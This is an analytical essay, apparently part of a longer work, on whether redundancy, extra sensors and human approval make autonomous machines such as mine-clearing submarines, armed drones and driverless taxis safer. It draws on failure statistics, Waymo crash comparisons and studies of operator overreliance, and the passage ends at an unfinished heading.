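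Measures that increase acceptance do not necessarily prevent accidents. Enforcing a rule against reckless flying probably does both, but putting a railway company's name on a drone may only make people feel better about it. Drone experts who support regulation may therefore expect it to prevent accidents, reassure people, or both. One of Wang's experts predicted that regulations would arise "in order to reassure people", while another complained that the rules made it impossible to show what the technology could do.

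These experts had volunteered after an earlier survey of 126 people about the acceptance of drones, and they had a working relationship with the researchers. One person did most of the coding of the interviews, which took three rounds, and Wang acknowledges that the interpretation is partly subjective. The interviews are also about what experts *think* the public fears. Several experts had found people more open to drones than expected, and said that the public usually gave feedback only to complain. Wang suggests that the experts may therefore have been too pessimistic about public opinion.

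### What regulators require

Regulators' preferences are easier to find than engineers' because regulators have to write them down. In the United States, the departments of defence and transport appear to favour opposite approaches. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares their policies using public documents from 2012 to 2018.

A Department of Defense directive from 2012 requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this phrase when it reissued the directive in 2023. By contrast, in its 2018 framework for self-driving vehicles, AV 3.0, the Department of Transportation no longer assumed that a vehicle needs a human driver. The framework is not formal policy, but Firlej and Taeihagh think it works as policy in practice. Some states still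 required a human in the vehicle, such as a safety driver.

The military's requirement for "human judgment" is less strict than it sounds, so it doesn't mean that the military trusts people while the transport department trusts machines. American officials avoided the word "control" because it might suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. A US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons argued that an operator who is only "reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgement, if any, and that people can also exercise judgement through automation. On this view, a commander who understands what the armed drone will do and decides when to launch it may have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

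The directive also relies heavily on the weapon working properly. It requires rigorous hardware and software checks, realistic tests, and training and procedures for the people who use the weapon. If the weapon can't complete an attack as its operator intended, it must stop or ask for further human input.

Firlej and Taeihagh describe these requirements as two types of human control. Direct control is how much the machine depends on a person, for instance whether an operator can override its decisions. Indirect control is how far people can trust the machine's performance. This is a helpful way to read the directive, but it stretches the word "control" too far for ordinary use. If the submarine's makers prove that it almost never mistakes a diver for a mine, they have increased indirect control without giving anyone the power to stop a detonation. An official who promises human control might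 therefore mean only better testing, which improves the machine but doesn't change the operator's role.

The two departments also regulate different decisions. Using a weapon involves deciding whom to attack, and many people want a human to be responsible for that decision even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. A driver only has to reach the destination without hitting anyone, so if software drives more safely, the main argument for a human driver disappears. The departments could therefore agree about how well people prevent accidents and still write different policies.

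Firlej and Taeihagh set out to clarify what officials mean by human control and did not examine whether the policies reduce accidents. They also had no access to classified documents, such as some rules of engagement, which may give operators more specific duties than the directive does.

European law combines the two responses more explicitly. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate articles on people and on technology for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions technical redundancy, such as backups, as one way to make a system robust. Neither article would apply to the submarine or the armed drone, because the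 Act exempts systems built exclusively for military purposes. But a company whose product is covered can't treat a spare component as a substitute for a human overseer, or vice versa.

For civilian drones, Europe's method of assessing risk (the specific operations risk assessment, or SORA) gives operators credit for both kinds of measure. They can lower the assessed danger to people on the ground by restricting where and when they fly, or by fitting a device such as a parachute, which at the lower of EASA's two levels must reduce the risk by about 90%. Suppose that an operator fits such a parachute and also agrees to cross a market square only when it holds a tenth of its usual crowd. If the risk is proportional to the number of people below, what remains is

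0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or 1% of the original risk. A second tenfold reduction from technology would have achieved the same result. The assessor therefore doesn't need a general preference for machines or people, but does need good evidence that the parachute will open and that the operator will stay away when the square is full.

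## Whether spare parts and better sensors prevent harm

European drone operators need evidence that a parachute will open before it counts in their favour, and anyone who buys a spare battery to prevent accidents should ask for similar evidence. The case for such purchases is a short argument:

1. Failures cause harm.
2. Redundancy makes failures rarer.
3. So redundancy makes harm rarer.

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job, so that another can take over if one fails. A few of the Australians who bought extra batteries for the submarine or the drone seem to have reasoned this way. Both premises hold for only some failures. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the spare creates no new danger and that its owner doesn't respond by using the machine more.

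### What a second battery adds

Suppose that the submarine needs one working battery and that any given battery fails on one mission in a thousand. (These figures are invented.) With two batteries, the submarine loses power only if both fail. If the failures are independent, so that one battery's failure makes the other's no more likely, the probabilities multiply:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one mission in a million. The second battery makes a loss of power a thousand times rarer, and a third would make it a thousand times rarer again.

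This multiplication also lets engineers claim reliability they could never observe. US regulators require each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, according to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a paper on how regulators use redundancy. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test a component for that long. But engineers can show that two components each fail rarely, assume the failures are independent, and multiply their probabilities. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that engineers can't test this assumption for software either, because doing so at such low failure rates would take just as long.

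Independence is doubtful even for batteries. Two batteries from the same factory, on the same charger and in the same hull, may both fail when the charger overheats or the hull leaks. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. Let *p* be the probability that a given battery fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause which disables both batteries. Each battery then has a probability β*p* of failing from a shared cause and (1 − β)*p* of failing by itself. The submarine loses power if the shared cause occurs or if both batteries happen to fail separately:

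P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]².

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, this gives

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one mission in ten thousand. That is ten times better than a single battery but a hundred times worse than independence promised. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks as β grows.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Missions on which both batteries fail | Improvement over one battery |
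|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 2 times |

When β is 10%, more than 99% of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. A third battery would therefore barely reduce the risk if the same causes disabled it too. The navy would reduce the risk more by putting the second battery in a separate compartment with its own charger, which lowers β, or by buying better batteries, which lowers *p*.

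Nobody knows β for a new machine. Engineers can estimate it from records of similar equipment, if there are any. Otherwise they have to guess, and if they guess 1% when β is actually 10%, the submarine will look about nine times as reliable as it is.

### Two accidents that were supposed to be impossible

Downer describes two aircraft on which every redundant system failed at once. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines within minutes while flying at 37,000 feet above the Indian Ocean. A 747 can fly relatively safely on one engine, and the industry considered the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The aircraft had flown into volcanic ash, which clogged every engine. It glided down out of the ash cloud, the engines restarted, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta.

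In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded with 285 passengers on board. The two wing engines still gave ample thrust, but shrapnel cut through all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. Any one of these systems would have been enough to control the aircraft. The manufacturer had given each system its own pumps and fluid, and the pumps drew on power sources of different designs. The industry had argued that "any knowledgeable, experienced person" would conclude that a triple failure could not happen, so crews had no training for one. The pilots regained some control by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and saved some of the passengers in a crash landing.

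A fifth engine would not have helped the 747, because the ash would have clogged it too. Engineers could do more to protect the DC-10, for example by routing the hydraulic lines farther apart or containing the shrapnel. The two accidents call for different precautions, although the beta-factor formula treats both as failures that disable every copy. Ash comes from outside and affects everything in the same environment, while the exploding engine damaged systems unrelated to thrust.

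Copies of a component can also share a design fault. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds into its first flight in 1996 after its guidance computer shut down because it could not handle a large number. The backup computer was identical and had shut down for the same reason within milliseconds of it. Maintenance errors can also make all the copies fail together. Downer mentions a Lockheed L-1011 on which the same staff had serviced all three engines and left the same seals out of each. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans must now have different people do the same job on each engine, which is a sociotechnical way of lowering β.

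A spare may also have failed before anyone needs it. In 1995, US regulators criticised the Boeing 737's rudder control because it relied mainly on one of its two slides and kept the other in reserve, where it could fail unnoticed. The submarine's second battery has the same weakness if the crew never runs the vessel on it.

Some spares add danger of their own. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, with engines so bad that each has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any flight. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, so the chance that a given engine explodes is 1%. The aircraft is lost if any engine explodes or if all of them merely stop:

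- with two engines, (1 − 0.99²) + 0.09² ≈ 2.8%;
- with four engines, (1 − 0.99⁴) + 0.09⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

Having four engines instead of two almost rules out a total loss of thrust, but it doubles the number of engines that can explode. Boeing used the same reasoning, with much smaller probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with four. A second battery can also catch fire, so a buyer should ask how it would fail as well as how often.

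### Programs that make the same mistakes

Hardware wears out partly at random. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* treats it as generally accepted that such failures are independent, but warns that this doesn't follow for software. A program fails when it meets an input that its author handled wrongly, rather than from wear, so an exact copy will fail on the same input, as happened on Ariane 5.

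One remedy is to have several teams write the program separately, run all the versions at once and use the majority's answer. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Working alone from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had checked extensively.

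Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If program *i* fails with probability *pᵢ* and failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given case is

P₀ = Π (1 − *pᵢ*),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = Σ *pᵢ*P₀ / (1 − *pᵢ*).

The probability that two or more programs fail together is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that this would happen in 127 cases in a million for the students' programs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, almost ten times as many. In two of those cases, eight programs failed together.

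The shared mistakes were often subtle errors in geometry. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to check for 180. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher can't fully explain them. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone.

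Knight and Leveson were cautious in their conclusions. The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. It showed that voting may work less well than the theory predicts, but not that voting is useless. Supporters of the method still objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of them had described the work inaccurately.

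*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems that write software. It used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the model or the language did not remove the shared failures, many of which came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson did not find that ambiguity caused the common faults in their experiment.

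But voting still cut failures by two thirds. A single program failed on an average of 387 cases in a million, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. This improvement is well worth having when extra programs cost almost nothing. Had the programs failed independently, though, the average trio would have failed on only about 0.3 cases in a million. (The 115 coincidences expected among the 1,128 pairs of programs average about 0.1 per pair, and each trio contains three pairs.) An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failures about 400-fold.

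The submarine's software has to tell a diver from a mine, a task less precisely defined than a geometry problem. If the navy bought three classifiers trained on the same sonar recordings, and few of those recordings included divers, all three might well give the same wrong answer, and a vote among them would not catch the error.

### What a second sonar adds

Either of two batteries can power the submarine, but two sonars can give conflicting readings, so engineers have to decide how the submarine should respond when they do. Suppose for now that the sonars err independently, and that each misses 5% of divers and raises a false alarm on 2% of the occasions when no diver is present. These figures are also invented.

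If either sonar can halt the detonation, the submarine misses a diver only when both sonars do, which happens 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. But it halts unnecessarily whenever either sonar raises a false alarm, which happens 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4% of the time. If both sonars must detect a diver to halt the detonation, false alarms fall to 0.02² = 0.04%, but misses rise to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% because the submarine misses a diver whenever either sonar does. The table adds a third option, a vote among three sonars.

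| Rule for halting the detonation | Divers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sonar | 5% | 2% |
| Two sonars, either can halt | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| Two sonars, both must agree | 9.75% | 0.04% |
| Three sonars, any two must agree | 0.73% | 0.12% |

Adding a second sonar nearly doubles the danger to divers if the wrong rule is used to combine the two readings. A buyer who adds sensors without asking about the rule therefore can't know whether the submarine has become safer. Three sonars whose readings are combined by a vote do better than one in both respects, which is the best argument for buying more than two.

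Whether the extra false alarms matter depends on how often divers are around. Suppose a diver is present at one in every thousand planned detonations. Over a thousand detonations, letting either of two sonars halt the submarine lowers the expected number of overlooked divers from 0.05 to 0.0025 and raises the number of false alarms from about 20 to about 40. That is roughly 410 extra halts for each diver saved. If a halt causes a half-hour delay in peacetime, a navy should accept this gladly. If ships are waiting under fire for a clear channel, the delays could also lead to deaths.

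Two sonars will not really err independently, because a diver close to the seabed returns a faint echo to both. If half of all misses have such a shared cause, the beta-factor formula gives

0.5 × 0.05 + (0.5 × 0.05)² ≈ 2.6%

when either sonar can halt the detonation. The second sonar then halves the misses instead of cutting them twentyfold.

Engineers can reduce the overlap by using sensors that work in different ways. Some aircraft, for example, measure their altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. The submarine could carry a camera as well as sonar, since a faint echo doesn't make a diver harder to see. Downer warns that even these sensors are not fully independent, because difficult conditions tend to occur together. Rough water near the shore could stir up enough mud to block the camera's view and make enough noise to interfere with the sonar. And if both sensors feed the same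 classifier, having two of them won't correct the error when it mislabels a diver.

### Reliable machines that do the wrong thing

Even perfect redundancy prevents only harm caused by failure. As Dobbe puts it, following Leveson, high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

 

An unreliable machine can still be safe if it has a safe way to fail. Knight and Leveson describe railway signalling around Gothenburg in which two separately written programs control the signals, and any disagreement turns the lights red. Bad programs would delay the trains but need not cause a collision. A drone over a city has no equivalent safe state, because it falls if it loses power. A submarine that loses power may stop without harming anyone, provided that its explosives can't go off and it doesn't drift into anyone's way. Losing power is therefore more likely to cause harm with the drone,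 so the case for a spare battery is stronger there.

Reliability isn't enough to prevent harm, because a machine can work perfectly and still do the wrong thing. *Less Manual Work for Safety Engineers* (Dantas, Kondeva and Nigam, 2020) distinguishes the loss of a function from an erroneous function. A car's cruise control might stop working, or it might keep working and calculate the wrong braking force. Engineers guard against a loss with a watchdog, which detects when a component goes silent but not when it sends wrong output. They catch errors with a safety monitor, which compares a component's inputs with its outputs and triggers a safe response if they don't fit.

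A larger battery keeps a drone carrying a bomb from falling, but it doesn't prevent the drone from striking the wrong target. It may even increase the number of wrong strikes. If 2% of strikes hit the wrong target, ten strikes produce 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 wrong strikes on average. If the larger battery lets the drone carry out twenty strikes, the expected number doubles to 0.4.

Suppose the drone makes ten flights a month, with one strike on each, and loses power on one flight in a thousand. It then falls 0.01 times a month on average. A second battery with a β of 10% lowers that to about 0.001, preventing 0.009 falls a month. If the air force uses the extra endurance to make two strikes per flight, it adds 0.2 wrong strikes a month, about 22 for every fall prevented. These figures are invented, but the battery would have to prevent far more falls, or far worse ones, to make up for the extra strikes.

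An air force might reply that it would have attacked all twenty targets anyway, with more flights or another aircraft. If so, the battery adds no wrong strikes and the people below are safer.

This argument counts against batteries as a remedy for wrong targets, but not against technology-centred remedies in general, since some deal with the error itself. Better target recognition that halved the error rate would bring the expected number of wrong strikes back to 0.2, even with twenty strikes. A safety monitor could also block any strike on a building listed as a hospital.

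### What aviation's record supports

Defenders of redundancy can point out that airliners depend on it and very rarely crash. Downer criticizes redundancy but agrees that it is indispensable and that aircraft are generally as safe as regulators predict. This safety record would be very hard to explain if common causes of failure made spare engines and hydraulic systems worthless.

But Downer doubts that the calculations are what make airliners safe. Regulators have extensive records of how earlier aircraft performed, and they insist that new designs closely resemble the old ones. A new airliner is therefore safe largely because its makers have learned from earlier accidents. Those accidents revealed hazards that no one had included in the calculations, such as volcanic ash and severed hydraulics.

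Aviation's record is good evidence that redundancy works as part of a design that engineers have corrected over decades, but much weaker evidence that a spare battery will make a new kind of submarine as reliable as multiplying the failure probabilities suggests. Downer notes that when a technology has no such history, regulators have to rely more heavily on the calculations, even though they have the least reason to trust them in those cases.

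### How often driverless cars crash

Driverless cars are the first autonomous machines to build a comparable record among the public. The best data are on Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

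| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that US regulators require, and human drivers' crashes using police records. Its method builds on *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article that covers the first 56.7 million miles and compares them with human figures for the same types of vehicle, road and place. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police.

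These adjustments are reasonable, but a company has an interest in choosing them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, provides an outside comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that happened off public roads or while the automation was off. They read the remaining reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

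Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven much less, it was 4% higher.

Journalists objected to how much sorting the comparison needed. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reported that the researchers discarded roughly a quarter of the crash reports, and Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, joked that one had to squint at the data to see the result. The Drive considered 64 crashes too few for firm conclusions. That is a small number, but it is enough to detect a difference this large. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction is between about 60% and 76%.

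The researchers' judgement is a more serious source of error, since they counted only 22% of all companies' 736 public-road crashes as worth reporting to the police. But the difference would disappear only if they had overlooked about two thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, calls reading the reports one by one unsustainable as the number of cars grows.

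Waymo's own figures have a different weakness. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupant to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. As a rough check, suppose that half of all Waymo's miles were empty and that every injury happened on the other half. The rate on those miles would then be 1.34, still 64% below the human rate. Removing the correction for unreported crashes as well would lower the human rate to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 48% below it. Both assumptions are harsher on Waymo than the truth. Empty seats also can't explain why its cars injured so few pedestrians.

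The comparison covers all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo acknowledges that it can't yet adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, and that it has no suitable public data on taxi drivers. Its advantage over a sober professional in a new car is probably smaller. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The record is also weak evidence about deaths, because at the US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

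Waymo may also not be typical of the industry. Other companies report their crashes but not their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. A company with a poor record has little reason to disclose its mileage.

Subject to those limits, there is good evidence that driverless cars can cause far fewer accidents than human drivers do, which counts against the assumption that safety requires a person at the controls. It is weaker evidence that spare parts prevent harm, because the figures compare an entire taxi service with ordinary driving. The lower accident rate could come from Waymo's sensors and software, but also from limits on where its cars drive and from the absence of drunk driving. No one has compared Waymo's cars with otherwise identical ones that had fewer sensors.

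The types of crashes that fell most suggest that better sensors may have helped. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96% and those with pedestrians by 93%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. IIHS likewise found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The reductions were larger for crashes the car could avoid by noticing someone in time than for those that depended on another driver noticing the car. Better perception would produce this pattern, but so would more cautious driving.

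Armed drones are unlikely to have a similar record because, as UNIDIR noted, it is hard to imagine anyone testing such weapons on that scale. Enemies will also try to fool the drones' sensors in ways that pedestrians in Phoenix would not.

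## Whether a human decision prevents harm

Waymo's cars have no driver, but they still send questions to remote staff when they are unsure. Many people trust an autonomous machine more if a human has a say in what it does, and their reasoning seems to be roughly this:

1. Machines make mistakes.
2. A person will notice the mistakes.
3. The person can act in time to stop them.
4. So human control prevents harm.

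Nobody disputes the first premise, but the other two hold only under certain conditions. The argument also assumes that the person sees the cases in which the machine is wrong and doesn't add new mistakes.

### Asking permission below 99%

Most respondents to the Australian survey wanted the submarine to ask an operator's permission when it was less than 99% certain that it had found a mine. Suppose that it finds 1,000 objects that it would otherwise detonate. It is at least 99% certain about 900 of them, and 0.5% of those are not mines. It is less certain about the other 100, and 10% of those are not mines. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Without an operator, the expected number of wrong detonations is

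900 × 0.005 + 100 × 0.10 = 4.5 + 10 = 14.5.

An operator who catches 80% of the errors among the doubtful objects prevents 8 of them, which leaves 6.5 errors in total. The rule therefore more than halves the errors. But 4.5 of the remaining 6.5 involve objects that the operator never sees, so even a perfect operator could prevent only two more.

The result is much worse if the software is overconfident, as it may be about objects unlike any in its training data. If 3% of the "certain" objects are not mines, the submarine makes 27 + 10 = 37 errors without the operator. The operator still prevents 8, so 29 remain.

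Whether it helps to require permission for every detonation depends on how well the operator handles ten times as many requests, most of them about real mines.

| Rule | Errors if 0.5% of "certain" cases are wrong | Errors if 3% of "certain" cases are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 14.5 | 37 |
| Permission below 99%, operator catches 80% | 6.5 | 29 |
| Permission every time, operator catches 80% | 2.9 | 7.4 |
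| Permission every time, operator catches 50% | 7.3 | 18.5 |

If the software's estimates are accurate, asking the operator every time is better only if the operator still catches more than 55% of the errors. If the software is overconfident, that threshold falls to 22%. A navy that doubts its software should therefore have it ask every time, even if bored operators miss more errors.

Operators also wrongly refuse some real mines, leaving them in the water where a ship might later hit one. If they refuse 5% of real mines, asking them about only the doubtful objects leaves 4 or 5 mines in the water, and asking them about every object leaves 49.

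### Whether people notice a machine's mistakes

Of the figures in the example, the 80% most needs evidence. Operators may catch far fewer errors if they accept a machine's output when their own evidence should have led them to reject it, which psychologists call overreliance. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, describe two kinds of error that overreliance causes. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation, for instance by approving a detonation beside a diver. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A machine that asks permission only in doubtful cases makes omission errors more likely, since the operator may assume all is well when it does not ask.

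*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily a machine could change people's minds. Participants in a simulated drone war saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking the place as holding enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right. The researchers had programmed the robot to disagree in half the rounds regardless of the truth, so its opinion was worthless as evidence.

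| | Students in a laboratory | American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to kill, after the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Participants deferred to the robot in most cases, even though it had told them it could be wrong and the researchers had shown them pictures of children whom a mistake might kill. A humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a camera-equipped box that displayed its assessments as text.

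Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to trust unreliable AI too much. But changing one's answer was not necessarily foolish. Participants were on average only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Anyone who believes that should usually defer to the robot. The belief was false, but the participants had little chance to find out. Suppose that someone who is right 72% of the time works with a robot that is right 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They disagree with probability

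0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 ≈ 0.32,

so six or more disagreements in 12 rounds would happen about one time in six, even with this excellent robot. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people assume a machine is competent than that they ignore signs of its incompetence. That is still bad news for anyone relying on an operator to catch errors in a new machine.

The researchers suggest making people think for themselves before they receive a machine's advice, which reduced overreliance in an earlier study about planning healthy meals. Their own participants had already committed to an answer, without a time limit, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. More deliberation may help, but probably not much when someone's only evidence is a vague memory.

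### When people ignore the machine

Experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in 2024 had a very different result. The participants were trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, 54 in the first round and 27 in the second. They played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In every clip, someone approached or walked past a colleague and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the participant had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had text labels, which could be right or wrong, like those of a vision AI, software that identifies objects on a screen. The second round used darker, blurred footage.

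The labels made no statistically significant difference in either round. The researchers think the scenes were simple enough for participants to trust their own eyes. But many decisions were wrong. In the clear version of one series, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94% when someone in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% when the same person held an oddly shaped camera, so about two thirds of participants would have shot the person holding the camera. These figures are for clips with a wrong label, but participants did not do significantly better with correct labels. A reliable label would have been very useful here, but participants seem to have made little use of the labels they had.

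Participants had good reason to ignore the labels. The design used equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels, so about half of those they saw were wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the system after its first mistake. The researchers suggest that future experiments use a system that is right 80% of the time. The samples were also small. For the blurred clips with the camera, the margin of error on the effect of a correct label was several times the estimated effect, so a moderate benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

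The trainee officers could see the person on the screen and tell when a label was wrong. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and no way to check the robot. This difference suggests that people rely on a machine most when they are least able to catch its mistakes, though the experiments differed in too many ways to prove it. If so, operators will defer most to the submarine in murky water, where a faint sonar echo gives them little information and the submarine is also most likely to be wrong.

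In both experiments, a person received advice and then made the decision. The results may not carry over to supervising a machine that acts by itself, which neither experiment tested, because a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong without being asked.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why supervising automation is difficult. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but then rely on a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. That person is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. Because the machine does the routine work, the person gets less practice at these tasks, and even less as the machine becomes more reliable.

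*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reviews later research on pilots that supports Bainbridge. As automation increases, pilots generally become less aware of what the aircraft is doing, and their skills decline. The paper's main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly by hand. One pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift. Lowering the nose corrects such a stall, and the crew had ample height to do it. But two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, where they monitored more than they flew.

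The warning system made matters worse. The computer treated the readings as invalid when the nose was extremely high, and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The pilots had the authority to act, working controls and several minutes, but they didn't understand what was happening.

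Human intervention turned a minor fault into a major accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water, so they switched off backup pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the reactor's core melted. The submarine's operator, who has only the sonar picture, could make a similar mistake.

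The two accidents are evidence against assuming that a human can take over successfully whenever the machine fails. They don't show that people should leave machines alone. Elish points out that automation has made flying much safer overall, but nobody knows how many failures pilots have quietly corrected.

### Who gets the blame

After both accidents, news reports focused on the operators' errors and said much less about the design of the controls. Elish calls an operator blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the system. Another of Elish's examples is the safety driver in Uber's fatal collision in Tempe.

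Operators don't take the blame after every accident. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, and the press blamed the software. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries had assigned the fault to the manufacturer. Elish chose all these cases to illustrate how operators can take the blame unfairly, so they can't show how often this happens. The official reports on Three Mile Island and Flight 447 also identified problems with the design, even if headlines didn't mention them.

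Misplaced blame is unfair and may also lead to more accidents. If a navy can blame a diver's death on the operator who approved the detonation, it has less reason to pay for better sonar. Requiring an operator's approval can then make the submarine less safe in the long run, even if the operator catches a few errors. This danger is plausible but not established, since nobody seems to have compared how quickly manufacturers correct faults with and without an operator to blame.

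### Acting in time

Noticing a mistake helps only if there is time to correct it. UNIDIR warns that operators may be unable to diagnose unexpected behaviour quickly enough when they do not fully understand a machine that acts without immediate instructions and gives them little feedback. An autonomous submarine deep under water could easily meet all three conditions. UNIDIR concludes that human-machine teams would not by themselves prevent accidents with autonomous weapons.

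Designers must also decide what the machine should do when a weak or jammed link keeps an answer from arriving. If the armed drone goes ahead without one, an enemy can remove the human decision by jamming the radio. If it waits, the enemy can stop the attack in the same way, so commanders will be tempted to let it go ahead. In peacetime the submarine can leave the mine where it is. A car that stops to wait in the middle of a junction may create a new hazard.

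Operators can also be too busy to answer. Suppose that one person answers an average of μ questions per hour from many machines, and that λ questions arrive per hour. If both the arrivals and the time needed for each answer vary randomly, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time between a question and its answer:

*W* = 1 / (μ − λ).

If an operator can answer 120 questions an hour and 60 arrive each hour, the average question is answered in one minute, including its time in the queue. The average rises to five minutes when 108 arrive and to an hour when 119 do. Beyond 120, the queue keeps growing. An arrangement that works well on a normal day can therefore fail when demand doubles.

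### The San Francisco power cut

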